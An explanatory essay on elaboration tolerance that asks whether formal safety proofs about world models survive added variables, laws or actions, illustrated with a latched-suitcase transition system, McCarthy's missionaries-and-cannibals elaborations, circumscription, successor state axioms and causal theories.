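# Elaboration tolerance and whether safety proofs survive adding variables to a world model

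## What a safety proof about a world model establishes

Elaboration tolerance is the ability to add new facts to a formal description without rewriting it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy set it as a goal for logical descriptions of actions and their effects. It matters for safety because a proof that a machine, a plan or an AI system is safe is always a proof about a description of that system and its surroundings. Such descriptions grow, for example when an engineer adds a sensor or an inspector finds a mechanism that nobody had written down. Someone then has to work out what the old proof still establishes, even if it was flawless.

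Software engineers already use proofs of this sort, and some researchers want them for AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe an approach with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof that covers every input, while weaker ones put an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme that aims to show fleets of AI agents modelling and verifying critical systems.

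The guarantee holds relative to the world model, and that qualification is easiest to examine on a model small enough to check by hand.

### What a world model contains

A world model is built from variables, which are features of the modelled world whose values can change over time, such as whether a latch is up. (Logicians who study action call them fluents.) A state gives a value to every variable, so three yes-or-no variables allow at most eight states. Actions take the world from one state to another according to causal laws, which are rules by which a condition or an action makes a variable take a value.

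*Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) uses a small formal language that shows the main kinds of law. Some laws state the effect of an action, such as that opening a latch causes it to be up. Static laws relate variables within a single state, such as that both latches being up causes the suitcase to be unlocked. The language also has conditions on when an action is possible, so in the suitcase example nobody can open a latch without holding its key. Other formalisms express the same information as a blocking law, which rules out an action under a stated condition.

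*Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin 1995) argues that constraints on truth values alone are too weak to determine what actions do. One of its examples is a switch that, when up, causes a lamp to be on. Read as a plain implication, this would equally allow the lamp being off to keep the switch down, whereas a causal law runs only from the switch to the lamp.

Static laws save the modeller from having to list every effect of an action. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives the example of changing the value of a pointer, a variable that holds a memory location, in a large C program. Working out by hand what happens to every other pointer is very hard, but the principle is simple: pointers to a common location must have the same value. The changes to the other pointers are indirect effects, meaning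 that they follow from the action through a static law and are not listed among the action's own effects.

That leaves everything an action does not touch. Toggling a latch does not repaint the room, and no modeller wants to write a law for each of the things it leaves alone. The remedy is inertia, the default that a variable keeps its value unless something causes it to change. Son and colleagues build it into an equation. Write $s$ for the state before an action $a$, $s'$ for a candidate state after it, and $e(a,s)$ for the direct effects of the action. Then $s'$ is a possible result exactly when

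$$s' = Cl\big(e(a,s) \cup (s \cap s')\big).$$

The overlap $s \cap s'$ contains the values that did not change, and $Cl$ adds whatever the static laws force. Every value in the new state must therefore be a direct effect, persist from the old state, or follow from the static laws.

*Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* gives an example that combines direct effects, indirect effects and inertia. At first $f$, $g$ and $h$ are false and $k$ is true. The action makes $f$ true. One static law makes $h$ true whenever $f$ is true and $g$ is false, and another makes $g$ true whenever $f$ is true and $h$ is false. In one possible result, $f$ is true as a direct effect, $h$ is true as an indirect effect, and $g$ and $k$ keep their values by inertia. In the other, $g$ and $h$ swap roles. So a model can allow more than one outcome for an action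 even though every law in it is definite, and a safety proof has to cover each one.

### The suitcase

The running example adapts the suitcase from Lin's 1995 paper. Lin's suitcase has two latches and a spring that opens the case when both are up. The example omits the spring for now, leaving three variables, `up1`, `up2` and `open`, and two actions, `toggle1` and `toggle2`, each of which flips one latch. Both latches start down and the case starts closed. The specification is that the case is never open.

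In *Reasoning about Action* (2011), a person can toggle a latch only while the case is closed. The toy version here follows Lee and Palla's *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014), which lets a person toggle either latch in any situation. This version needs four causal laws: `toggle1` makes `up1` true if it was false and false if it was true, and `toggle2` does the same to `up2`.

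No law mentions `open`, so inertia determines its value, as the equation above shows. If everything starts false, performing `toggle1` has the direct effect of making `up1` true. Consider a possible result in which latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the case is open. This result shares only "latch 2 is down" with the old state. Adding the direct effect gives a right-hand side of "latch 1 is up" and "latch 2 is down", with nothing about the case being open. The two sides differ, so this result doesn't satisfy the equation. If the case stays closed, the two sides agree.

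These laws and the starting condition make up a transition system, which consists of a formula for the initial states and a formula for the steps. A prime marks a variable's value after a step.

$$I:\quad \neg \mathit{up1} \wedge \neg \mathit{up2} \wedge \neg \mathit{open}$$

$$T_1:\quad (\mathit{up1}' \leftrightarrow \neg \mathit{up1}) \wedge (\mathit{up2}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{up2}) \wedge (\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open})$$

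$$T_2:\quad (\mathit{up1}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{up1}) \wedge (\mathit{up2}' \leftrightarrow \neg \mathit{up2}) \wedge (\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open})$$

A step is any pair of states that satisfies $T_1$ or $T_2$. With so few states, the whole system fits in a table.

| State | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Case | `toggle1` leads to | `toggle2` leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | down | down | closed | B | C |
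| B | up | down | closed | A | D |
| C | down | up | closed | D | A |
| D | up | up | closed | C | B |
| E | down | down | open | F | G |
| F | up | down | open | E | H |
| G | down | up | open | H | E |
| H | up | up | open | G | F |

A run is a sequence of states that begins at the start state and moves by permitted steps, and a state is reachable if some run contains it. From A, the toggles reach only B, C and D, each within two steps. No law in this model forbids the other four states, in which the case is open, but they are unreachable from A because no step opens or closes the case. If the case had started open, it would have stayed open.

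### The proof

A safety property is a claim that no reachable state, or no finite run, is bad in some specified way. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour.) If the claim is false, some finite run shows that it is. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) defines a counterexample as a run that ends in a state where the property fails. For the suitcase, a counterexample would be a sequence of toggles that leaves the case open.

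Nobody can try every list of toggles, because there are $2^n$ lists of length $n$ and no limit on $n$. The usual solution is to find an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and preserved by every step. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives the three checks a candidate condition must pass to prove a system safe. One candidate here is "the case is not open".

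1. Initiation: every initial state satisfies the condition. $I \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{open}$ holds because $\neg\mathit{open}$ is one of the three parts of $I$.
2. Consecution: a step from a state that satisfies the condition leads to another that satisfies it. $\neg\mathit{open} \wedge (T_1 \vee T_2) \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{open}'$ holds because $T_1$ and $T_2$ both contain $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$.
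3. Safety: the condition excludes every bad state. The bad states are those with $\mathit{open}$ true, so this amounts to $\neg\mathit{open} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{open}$.

The first check shows that the condition holds for runs of length zero, and the second shows that if it holds at the end of any run, it still holds after one more step. By induction, the case is closed at the end of every run. The third check shows that the invariant implies the specification, which is trivial here because they are the same sentence.

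They often differ. Suppose the specification were "the case is never open while latch 1 is down". All four reachable states satisfy it, so it is true of the model. But it fails consecution, because state H, with the case open and both latches up, satisfies it, and `toggle1` leads from H to G, which does not. H is unreachable, but the check looks at a single step and ignores how the system got there. Adding "the case is not open" to the condition gives a stronger one that passes all three checks. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* defines this as an inductive strengthening, and finding one usually takes most of the effort in larger systems.

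A strengthening always exists for a model like this one. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) states that a transition system over yes-or-no variables is safe if and only if it has an inductive invariant that proves it safe. If the system is safe, the set of reachable states is always such an invariant. This guarantee of a proof does not extend to programs in general. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) treats the safety of a program as a $\Pi_1$ statement, meaning a claim that a mechanically checkable condition holds in each of an unlimited number of cases, and points out that some safe programs have no safety proof in the chosen mathematical theory.

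The second check in the suitcase proof rests entirely on $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$, a formula that none of the four causal laws contains. Lin's 2003 paper shows where such a formula comes from. Its inertia axiom makes a variable true after an action exactly when something causes it to be true, or when it was already true and nothing causes it to be false. The theory then assumes that the stated causes are the only ones. Because there is no law about `open`, nothing causes it to be true or false, and the axiom reduces to "open afterwards if and only if open before". The proof therefore depends on a premise about the complete list of laws, which is that none of them changes `open`.

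### The model and the suitcase

Completing the three checks proves that this model has the property. The theorem is about a mathematical object with eight states, four causal laws and a fixed starting point, so unless the proof contains an error, no later discovery about luggage can refute it.

The claim that the suitcase on the table will never come open also requires the model to fit that suitcase. For a safety property, the model may allow behavior that the real suitcase can't produce. If latch 2 has rusted solid, the suitcase goes through fewer sequences of states than the model allows, and a proof that covers all of the model's runs covers those too. The proof no longer covers everything if the suitcase can do something that corresponds to no run of the model. For example, a hard kick might open it, and no proof about A to H can exclude the kick, because the model has no such action.

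*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* makes the same separation for verified programs. According to the paper, a proof that a verifier has accepted guarantees a safe deployed system only if four further conditions hold. One is that the verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only real proofs. Because the verifier is a program, its soundness is itself a $\Pi_1$ statement and needs its own argument. Another condition is that the mathematical definitions are adequate. Otherwise, a system may satisfy the formal definition of "safe" without being safe in the sense anyone meant. The suitcase example can fail this condition too. If `open` means that the lid is fully raised, a thief who slides a hand through a gap has not violated the specification.

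Suppose an inspector finds the spring that the model left out and adds a static law to describe it. The result is a second model with the same three variables and the same two toggles. The theorem about the first model is still true, but it does not cover the second. In the second model, the sentence "the case is never open" applies to a different set of runs, so it needs its own proof and may not have one. Adding a variable for the colour of the case and an action that repaints it would also produce a second model. Most people would expect the old result to carry over to that model, but proving that it does requires a checkable reason why the new part is irrelevant.

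Mathematics alone cannot settle whether a model fits the world, because that is partly an empirical matter. But whether a result about one model also holds for another is a mathematical question with a definite answer, even if that answer is hard to find. When a world model is extended with new variables, causal laws or actions, the questions for any safety proof about it are whether the larger model still has the safety property and how much of the old proof must be redone to find out.

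## McCarthy's goal: formalisms that accept new facts without being rewritten

By 1983, McCarthy thought that people should be able to extend a formal description of everyday facts by adding sentences to it, without having to take back old sentences or, worse, change what the terms mean. One of his examples was the blocks world, a standard AI test problem in which a program moves blocks around. The usual formalisms treated each move as indivisible. In English, we can say that someone moved a block from A to B and then dropped it on the way to C, but a formalism with only completed moves can't describe the drop.

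He similarly complained that programmers generally have to read a program before they can change it, which he compared to educating a person by brain surgery. A speaker of English can change what a listener does without knowing how the listener's brain works.

In the draft *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, McCarthy (1988) objected to the textbook advice on building models, which is to decide which phenomena matter and then choose a language for them. He argued that in ordinary life nobody can settle the relevant facts in advance. Suppose a program plans trips from an airline timetable, and the newspapers report that a summit is about to open in Moscow. An experienced travel agent might send the client through another city, but the program has no way to use the news. McCarthy proposed attaching each fact to a context, meaning the assumptions that a user of the fact would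 ordinarily make. A program could then switch to a context in which some of those assumptions no longer hold.

McCarthy gave the idea its full treatment in *Elaboration Tolerance*, a paper he presented in January 1998 and kept revising. In the 2003 revision, he calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is convenient to modify facts written in it to account for new phenomena or changed circumstances (McCarthy, 2003). Tolerance is therefore a matter of degree. The definition covers how easily a description can be changed, but not which old conclusions will still follow afterwards.

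### The puzzle and its three-number state

McCarthy's test case is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals on either bank ever outnumber the missionaries there, they eat them. How can everyone cross safely?

The computer scientist Saul Amarel proposed describing a state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and this solution takes 11 crossings:

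$$331 \to 310 \to 321 \to 300 \to 311 \to 110 \to 221 \to 020 \to 031 \to 010 \to 021 \to 000$$

Two cannibals row over, one brings the boat back, and so on. It is easy to miss the sixth step, from 110 to 221, in which a missionary and a cannibal both return.

Amarel's description counts people instead of naming them, so it has only 32 states and a program can search them all. *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), from McCarthy's files, compares this with a version that names each person, which has 128 states. But the small state space becomes a handicap when a program has to solve modified versions of the puzzle, a goal the notes also set out.

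McCarthy shows why by writing Amarel's version out in set theory. The states are all triples whose first two numbers run from 0 to 3 and whose last is 0 or 1. A list gives the five possible boatloads. The number of missionaries on the far bank is defined as three minus the number on the starting bank. Every line is a definition, and together they are enough to prove that the state 000 is attainable. None of them mentions a river or a boat, so, as with the suitcase, someone has to argue separately that the result fits the puzzle.

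Suppose rowing requires oars and there is one on each bank. The triple cannot record where they are, so the modeller has to define new states and revise the formulas that use the triple's components. If only one of the missionaries can row, the counts cannot show which bank he is on. If missionaries can convert a cannibal, subtracting from three gives the wrong answer, because the number of missionaries is no longer constant. McCarthy attributes most of this intolerance to fixing the state space in the axioms.

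### Adding a sentence to a rule that will not bend

His alternative is the situation calculus, a logical language that treats situations as objects and describes the situation that results from each action. It doesn't list every situation in advance, which leaves room for new variables. One of its rules for the puzzle limits the size of a group $g$ that can cross:

$$\mathit{Crossable}(g) \rightarrow 0 < |g| < 3$$

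Suppose we learn that one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. A modeller could open the rule and replace $|g|$ with $|g \setminus \{\mathit{Jesus}\}|$, so that Jesus doesn't count towards the limit. McCarthy calls this "education by brain surgery", because it only works for someone who knows how the original rule was written. He wants additive elaborations, which leave every old sentence alone. For this case he offers a new sentence:

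$$\mathit{Crossable}(g) \rightarrow \mathit{Crossable}(g \cup \{\mathit{Jesus}\})$$

In ordinary logic, however, adding the new sentence to the old rule stops most pairs from using the boat, when it should have let more people cross the river. If two cannibals can cross, the new sentence implies that they can also cross with Jesus. That makes a group of three, which the old rule forbids, so the two cannibals can't cross at all.

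The addition works as intended only if it overrides the old limit, and in ordinary logic a new premise never overrides an old one. This is why McCarthy says that elaboration tolerance requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which adding a premise can withdraw a conclusion. The oars example requires it too, because a solver who hears nothing about oars assumes that the boat is usable as it stands, and has to drop that assumption when someone mentions them. McCarthy proposed using some form of circumscription, a technique that assumes as few exceptions as possible, but he left open which parts of the description it should apply to.

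### What the elaborations do to the puzzle

The 2003 revision lists 20 elaborations. People generally agree on what each one means and on whether a proposed solution to the changed puzzle is acceptable. The table gives eight of them, with the corrected result for the larger boat.

| Change to the puzzle | Can everyone cross? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a different hat, and people can swap hats | Yes | The old plan works without any swaps |
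| There are four missionaries and four cannibals | No | See the proof below |
| There is an oar on each bank, and two people need both | Yes | A cannibal fetches the far oar, which leaves the original puzzle |
| The missionaries cannot row | No | Every solution puts two missionaries in the boat together at some point |
| One of four missionaries is Jesus | Yes, with four cannibals | He can cross on foot beside a full boat |
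| There is a bridge | Yes, for any number | This assumes that two people can cross it at once |
| There is an island | Yes, for any number | The cannibals wait there while the missionaries cross |
| The boat holds three | Yes, for up to five of each | See below |

The size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. Adding hats introduces six objects and a new kind of action, yet the old plan still works. No plan works with four missionaries and four cannibals instead of three of each, even though this change adds no new kind of object or action.

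The claim that four pairs can't cross is a safety property in the sense used for the suitcase. No reachable state has everyone on the far bank, so the bad state here is the travellers' goal. McCarthy's recipe for proving such a claim is essentially to find an inductive invariant that excludes the goal, except that an action may either preserve the invariant or lead to a state in which the cannibals eat someone. For four pairs and a boat for two, a condition that works is that the boat is either on the starting bank with at least three missionaries or on the far bank with at most two.

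If all four missionaries are on the starting bank, at most two can leave on an outward trip. If three are there, so are three cannibals, and two missionaries leaving together would leave the third outnumbered. So only one can go, which makes two on the far bank. When the far bank has two missionaries, at least one of them must be in the boat on the return trip, because cannibals returning without a missionary would leave the two missionaries on the starting bank outnumbered. If the far bank has fewer than two, the starting bank already has at least three. The condition therefore always holds, and it rules out four missionaries on the far bank.

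A boat for three breaks this proof in two places, both on outward trips. From a bank with four missionaries and one cannibal, three missionaries can now leave safely, which makes three on the far bank. From a bank with three of each, all three missionaries can leave together, because no missionary stays behind to be eaten, and that makes four on the far bank. As with the suitcase, a failed check doesn't by itself make the property false, but here it is false, as a plan with nine crossings shows. Three cannibals cross and one returns, two missionaries cross and one of each returns, and then three missionaries cross. A cannibal takes the boat back, three cannibals cross, one returns, and the last two cross.

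McCarthy wrote that a boat for three would let four pairs cross but not five. He was wrong about five pairs, and in a note dated September 2003 he reported that Joohyung Lee, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, had shown that they can cross. In *Automated Reasoning about Actions* (2005), Lee used a program to find that five pairs need at least 11 crossings. He also verified that six pairs can't cross in any number of steps. His invariant, which has the same form as the one above, is that the boat is either on the starting bank with at least four missionaries or on the far bank with at most three.

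This elaboration is among the easiest to state, since it only raises one number by one, yet the person who introduced the subject misjudged the change's consequences. Even in a formalism that tolerated the change perfectly, someone would have had to compute the answer again.

### Kinds of elaboration

McCarthy also sorts elaborations by the difficulty they cause. Several formalisms can already handle new objects, actions, effects and preconditions as added sentences, if the additions come before the nonmonotonic reasoning starts. The oars combine several of these, since they are new objects, people can pick them up, and rowing now requires them.

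In English, we can change a parameter of the missionaries and cannibals problem by saying that there are four of each, but in ordinary logic, adding that sentence to a theory that already has three of each produces a contradiction. McCarthy accepts "minor brain surgery" here, in which the modeller replaces certain occurrences of the number 3. The modeller has to know which ones to replace, because the 3 in the crossing rule limits the boat to two people and should stay.

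Other elaborations turn a fixed property into a variable. In the original puzzle, each person is permanently either a cannibal or a missionary. If three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him, whether someone is a cannibal depends on the situation, and every sentence that mentions the property needs an extra argument. McCarthy suspected that making every property situation-dependent from the start leads to an infinite regress, though he admitted that he couldn't formulate the problem.

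A modeller may also have to split one entity into two, for example by dividing the cannibals into strong and weak ones with different properties. This affects specifications as well as models, since it may no longer be clear which group a sentence about "the cannibals" refers to.

Two descriptions with the same logical consequences can give different results when a parameter changes, a complication that McCarthy credits to Tom Costello. Suppose one version of the story says that there are three missionaries and the boat holds two, and another says that there are three missionaries and the boat holds one fewer than the number of missionaries. These descriptions are logically equivalent. But if the numbers of missionaries and cannibals are both changed to four, the boat still holds two in the first version and the puzzle has no solution, while in the second it holds three and everyone can cross.

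McCarthy concludes that translating a story into logic and keeping only its consequences can lose the information that determines how it responds to a change. The same is true of verified models. Two models with the same states and steps have the same safety properties, so verifying those properties can't distinguish them. Yet the same edit can leave a property true in one model and false in the other. Even a complete list of what has been proved about a model therefore doesn't determine what will be true after an edit. That also depends on how the modeller wrote the model, particularly on whether a number was entered directly or calculated from another number.

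In ordinary logic, this trouble comes only from replacing sentences, because two equivalent descriptions stay equivalent when you add the same sentence to both. Nonmonotonic formalisms don't guarantee this. If both stories say that there are three of each unless stated otherwise, they still agree on every conclusion, but adding "there are four of each" to both makes their conclusions differ, even though the original sentences are unchanged.

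### Later formalisms on the same list

Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, modelled the 19 elaborations that the list then contained. They used a temporal action logic, which describes actions along an explicit timeline, and organized it like an object-oriented program. A modeller defines a general class, such as boats, and can later add a subclass that inherits the general rules and overrides some of them. To make the test harder, they wrote the limit of two passengers into the original boat class. For the boat that holds three, they added a subclass with its own limit. The old rule stayed in the text, but it contained a condition that switched it off wherever a subclass overrode it.

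In all 19 cases, they left every sentence of the general description unchanged, partly by separating it from the description of the particular problem. The problem description, which they wrote afresh each time, contained the numbers of people, the banks and the connections between places. For four missionaries and four cannibals, they wrote 4 where the original had 3, an edit McCarthy had counted as minor surgery.

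Their system found plans for 17 of the elaborations. The other two, with four missionaries and four cannibals and with missionaries who cannot row, have no solution, but Gustafsson and Kvarnström did not prove this within the logic. Their procedure requires the plan's length to be set in advance, and failing to find a plan of one length does not rule out longer ones. Some elaborations that were easy to state also took much longer to solve. The original puzzle took 1.5 seconds and the version with a bridge took 1.6, but the version with an island took 165.5, although they modelled it by adding one object and changing the numbers of people. They caution that such timings depend heavily on how the modeller writes each elaboration.

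Another approach uses the Causal Calculator, a program that, according to Texas Action Group's *The Causal Calculator*, originated in Norman McCain's 1997 dissertation and uses ideas from satisfiability planning. Satisfiability planning turns the search for a plan into a search for values that make a logical formula true. Lifschitz (2000) formalized ten of the elaborations in *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*. As Lee describes it, he put their common content in a shared part and expressed each elaboration by adding a few statements.

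In his own version, Lee attached an exception label to almost every law, so that the limit on the boat is, in effect, "the capacity is two unless exception 10 applies". To enlarge the boat, he added one statement that exception 10 applies and another that the capacity is three. He could do this without rewriting the earlier text only because the original modeller had already attached an exception label to each law that might have to be withdrawn.

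Labels do not help with a constraint that nobody wrote. Lee tried adding a second boat, which is not on McCarthy's list. With one boat, the model needed no law against two cannibals leaving a bank that holds only one, because that would leave minus one cannibal there and the model does not allow negative counts. With two boats, another cannibal can arrive at the same moment, which brings the count to zero, so the model allows the impossible departure. Lee had to add a law that no more people can leave a bank than are on it.

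The action language Modular-E addresses a related problem with preconditions. If a modeller lists the conditions for each action explicitly, every new static law may require checking all the lists by hand. Modular-E also derives implicit limits on actions from the static laws and from how effects interact, which spares the modeller much of that work.

Even when a formalism accepts an elaboration, the English sentence behind it may not determine its consequences. McCarthy makes this distinction, noting that "one of the missionaries is Jesus" could have consequences unrelated to walking on water. Three formalizations of his sentence about converting cannibals led to solutions of different lengths. Lifschitz did not allow a conversion on one bank while people were crossing the river, and his solution took ten steps. Lee allowed it and needed nine. In Gustafsson and Kvarnström's version, conversion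 happens automatically whenever the right people are together, and the plan has eleven steps after the initial state.

How easily a formalism accepts a new fact doesn't determine whether its old conclusions still hold. McCarthy says any reasoning that establishes a plan without hats should remain valid when hats are added. But he also imagines later adding that the largest cannibal won't eat the smallest missionary if that missionary is wearing the largest missionary's hat. A proof that some group cannot cross would then have to take hats into account.

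## How an added fact withdraws a conclusion

The proof that the suitcase never opens uses classical logic, which is monotonic. This means that if a set of sentences $T$ proves $p$, then $T$ together with any further sentence also proves $p$. Each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, and adding premises doesn't change that. The nonmonotonic reasoning that McCarthy asked for lacks this property.

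A second argument for monotonicity uses interpretations, which assign meanings and truth values to the symbols of a theory. A theory classically implies $p$ if $p$ is true in every interpretation that satisfies the theory. Adding sentences can rule out some of these interpretations but can't introduce new ones, so the larger theory still implies $p$.

Verifiers use classical logic, which is monotonic, yet a property they have proved can fail once an engineer adds a law. The suitcase proof, for example, relied on the formula $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$, which follows only if the list of laws is complete. When someone adds a law that opens the case, the laws have to be translated into formulas again, and a different formula replaces the old one. The new theory lacks a premise that the old proof used, so monotonicity doesn't apply.

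Reasoning from the list of laws is therefore nonmonotonic, even though reasoning from the formulas is monotonic. Every formalism for action needs some way to state that the list is complete, and how it does this determines what happens when laws are added.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's own method was circumscription, which he published in 1980. He developed it because nobody can finish listing the conditions for an action to succeed. A rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can think of further requirements. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagines giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. If bridges are excluded, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse.

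Circumscription answers him by assuming that a chosen property applies to as few things as the stated facts allow. Let $A(P)$ be a theory that may mention a property $P$, and let $A(\Phi)$ be the same theory with $P$ replaced by some other property $\Phi$. Circumscribing $P$ adds the following formula for every choice of $\Phi$:

$$A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

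If $\Phi$ meets all the conditions that the theory places on $P$, and everything with $\Phi$ also has $P$, then nothing else has $P$.

Take a theory with two facts, that $b$ is a boat and that $r$ is a river, and circumscribe the property of being a bridge. Let $\Phi$ be false of everything. Since "bridge" does not appear in the theory, replacing it with $\Phi$ changes nothing, so $A(\Phi)$ holds. The second condition holds because nothing has $\Phi$. The formula then implies that nothing is a bridge.

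If the modeller now adds the fact that $k$ is a bridge, then with the same $\Phi$, $A(\Phi)$ includes the false claim that $k$ has $\Phi$. The left side of the formula is therefore false, and nothing follows from it. Choosing "is identical to $k$" for $\Phi$ instead lets us conclude that $k$ is the only bridge. The old conclusion no longer follows, although the modeller changed neither of the original facts.

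Circumscription uses only the minimal interpretations of a theory. An interpretation is minimal if no other interpretation satisfies the theory with the same objects and the same facts about everything else, but with fewer things that have $P$. The earlier argument for monotonicity fails here because, although adding a sentence still removes interpretations, one that was not minimal before can become minimal when smaller ones are removed. The interpretation in which $k$ is the only bridge was not minimal at first, because there was a smaller one with no bridges, but the new fact eliminates the smaller one.

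The modeller has to choose carefully which property to circumscribe, because minimising all unmentioned objects would also leave the boat without oars. McCarthy instead assumes that a boat is usable unless something prevents it, and minimises the things that prevent it. The drawback, as he admits, is that "something wrong with the boat" becomes an object in the theory.

McCarthy describes the results of circumscribing a collection of facts A as "conjectures that A includes all the relevant facts". In a puzzle, everyone accepts the convention that nothing unmentioned exists, so circumscription can serve as a rule of inference. Someone who met six travellers at a real river would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis. A program could act on such a conclusion immediately or look for more facts first.

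McCarthy also considered the suggestion that a reasoner should give the bridge a low probability. His main reply was that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, and usually have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. An engineer likewise can't assign a probability to a mechanism they haven't thought of.

### Successor state axioms

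The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Writing a separate sentence for each case takes on the order of $2 \times A \times F$ sentences for $A$ actions and $F$ variables, according to *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models*, or about 20,000 sentences for 100 actions and 100 variables. Reiter's solution, in *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991), puts the "nothing else" condition into one ordinary formula for each variable.

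In Reiter's approach, the modeller lists the conditions under which an action makes a variable $F$ true, written $\gamma_F^+$, and the conditions under which one makes it false, written $\gamma_F^-$. The completeness assumption is that these lists are exhaustive. If no action makes $F$ both true and false at once, the lists compile into a successor state axiom:

$$F(do(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; \gamma_F^+(a,s) \,\vee\, \big(F(s) \wedge \neg\gamma_F^-(a,s)\big)$$

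Here $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from performing action $a$ in situation $s$. As in Lin's inertia axiom, the variable is true after the action if and only if either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

For the suitcase, both lists for `open` are empty, which gives the formula that the safety proof used. Suppose the modeller now learns that a kick opens the case. If the new effect goes into the list before compilation, $\gamma_{\mathit{open}}^+$ becomes $a = \mathit{kick}$, and the axiom becomes

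$$\mathit{open}(do(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; a = \mathit{kick} \,\vee\, \mathit{open}(s)$$

With the new fact added, the theory no longer implies that every action leaves a closed case closed, but it still implies that the two toggles leave it closed.

Suppose instead that the modeller keeps the compiled axiom and adds the sentence "the case is open after any kick". The case starts closed, and the old axiom implies that it stays closed after a kick, which contradicts the new sentence. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. The claim that the case never opens therefore still follows, as monotonicity requires, but so does its negation.

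The same mistake is harder to notice in a transition system. The formula for a kick would contain both $\mathit{open}'$ and $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$. No step from a closed state satisfies both, so a closed case can't be kicked in the model. A checker that searches only for bad runs would find none and report that the case never opens. To catch the error, someone has to check separately that each action has a result wherever it is supposed to be possible.

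This is why several formalisms handle McCarthy's elaborations only if they are added before the nonmonotonic reasoning starts. The nonmonotonic step is compiling the axiom, which produces an ordinary classical sentence that no later addition can override.

The completeness assumption can also be false from the start. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* points out that a constraint on states may implicitly contain effects that are missing from the lists. A modeller who checks only the laws that name an action would overlook them. Lin deals with this by including the static laws among the possible causes before deriving the axiom. The model may also omit some actions altogether. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides (2005) note that the basic situation calculus covers only known actions, with no hidden outside actions or unnamed events.

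### Causal theories

A causal theory puts the "nothing else" condition in the test for which interpretations count, rather than in the rules. Giunchiglia, Lee and colleagues define this test in two steps in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, building on work by Norman McCain and Hudson Turner. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) writes a rule as $F \Leftarrow G$, which means that there is a cause for $F$ whenever $G$ holds.

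The reduct $T^I$ of a theory $T$ under an interpretation $I$ is the set of left-hand sides of all rules whose right-hand sides are true in $I$. The interpretation $I$ is causally explained if it is the only one that satisfies the reduct, meaning that the facts true in $I$ are exactly those that have a cause in the theory. The theory's conclusions are the statements that hold in all the explained interpretations.

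The uniqueness requirement means that each value needs a cause. If a theory has a single yes-or-no variable and no rules, its reduct is empty and every interpretation satisfies it, so the theory explains neither value. Inertia therefore has to be written as a rule that supplies a cause.

Consider the state of the suitcase just after someone has kicked it, with `open` as the only variable. The case was closed before the kick, so the inertia rule is $\neg\mathit{open} \Leftarrow \neg\mathit{open}$. If the case is still closed, that is enough to explain why. The table tests both possible results, with this rule alone and then with the added rule $\mathit{open} \Leftarrow \top$, which states that the kick opens the case unconditionally. ($\top$ is a sentence that is always true.)

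| Result of the kick | Reduct with inertia only | Explained? | Reduct with the added rule | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | $\{\neg\mathit{open}\}$ | Yes | $\{\neg\mathit{open},\ \mathit{open}\}$ | No, because nothing satisfies both |
| Open | $\{\,\}$ | No, because both results satisfy it | $\{\mathit{open}\}$ | Yes |

Adding one rule has created an explanation and removed another, so the theory now implies that the case is open after the kick instead of closed. The inertia rule is unchanged, and no contradiction arises.

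A weaker addition is $\mathit{open} \Leftarrow \mathit{open}$. As a classical implication, it is a tautology, so adding it would change nothing. As a causal rule, it means that if the case is open, its being open has a cause. Both results then pass the test, so the theory no longer implies that the case is closed, but it doesn't imply that the case is open either. The rule represents a kick that may or may not open the case. An added law can therefore stop a safety property from following from the theory, even when the theory doesn't imply that the property will be violated.

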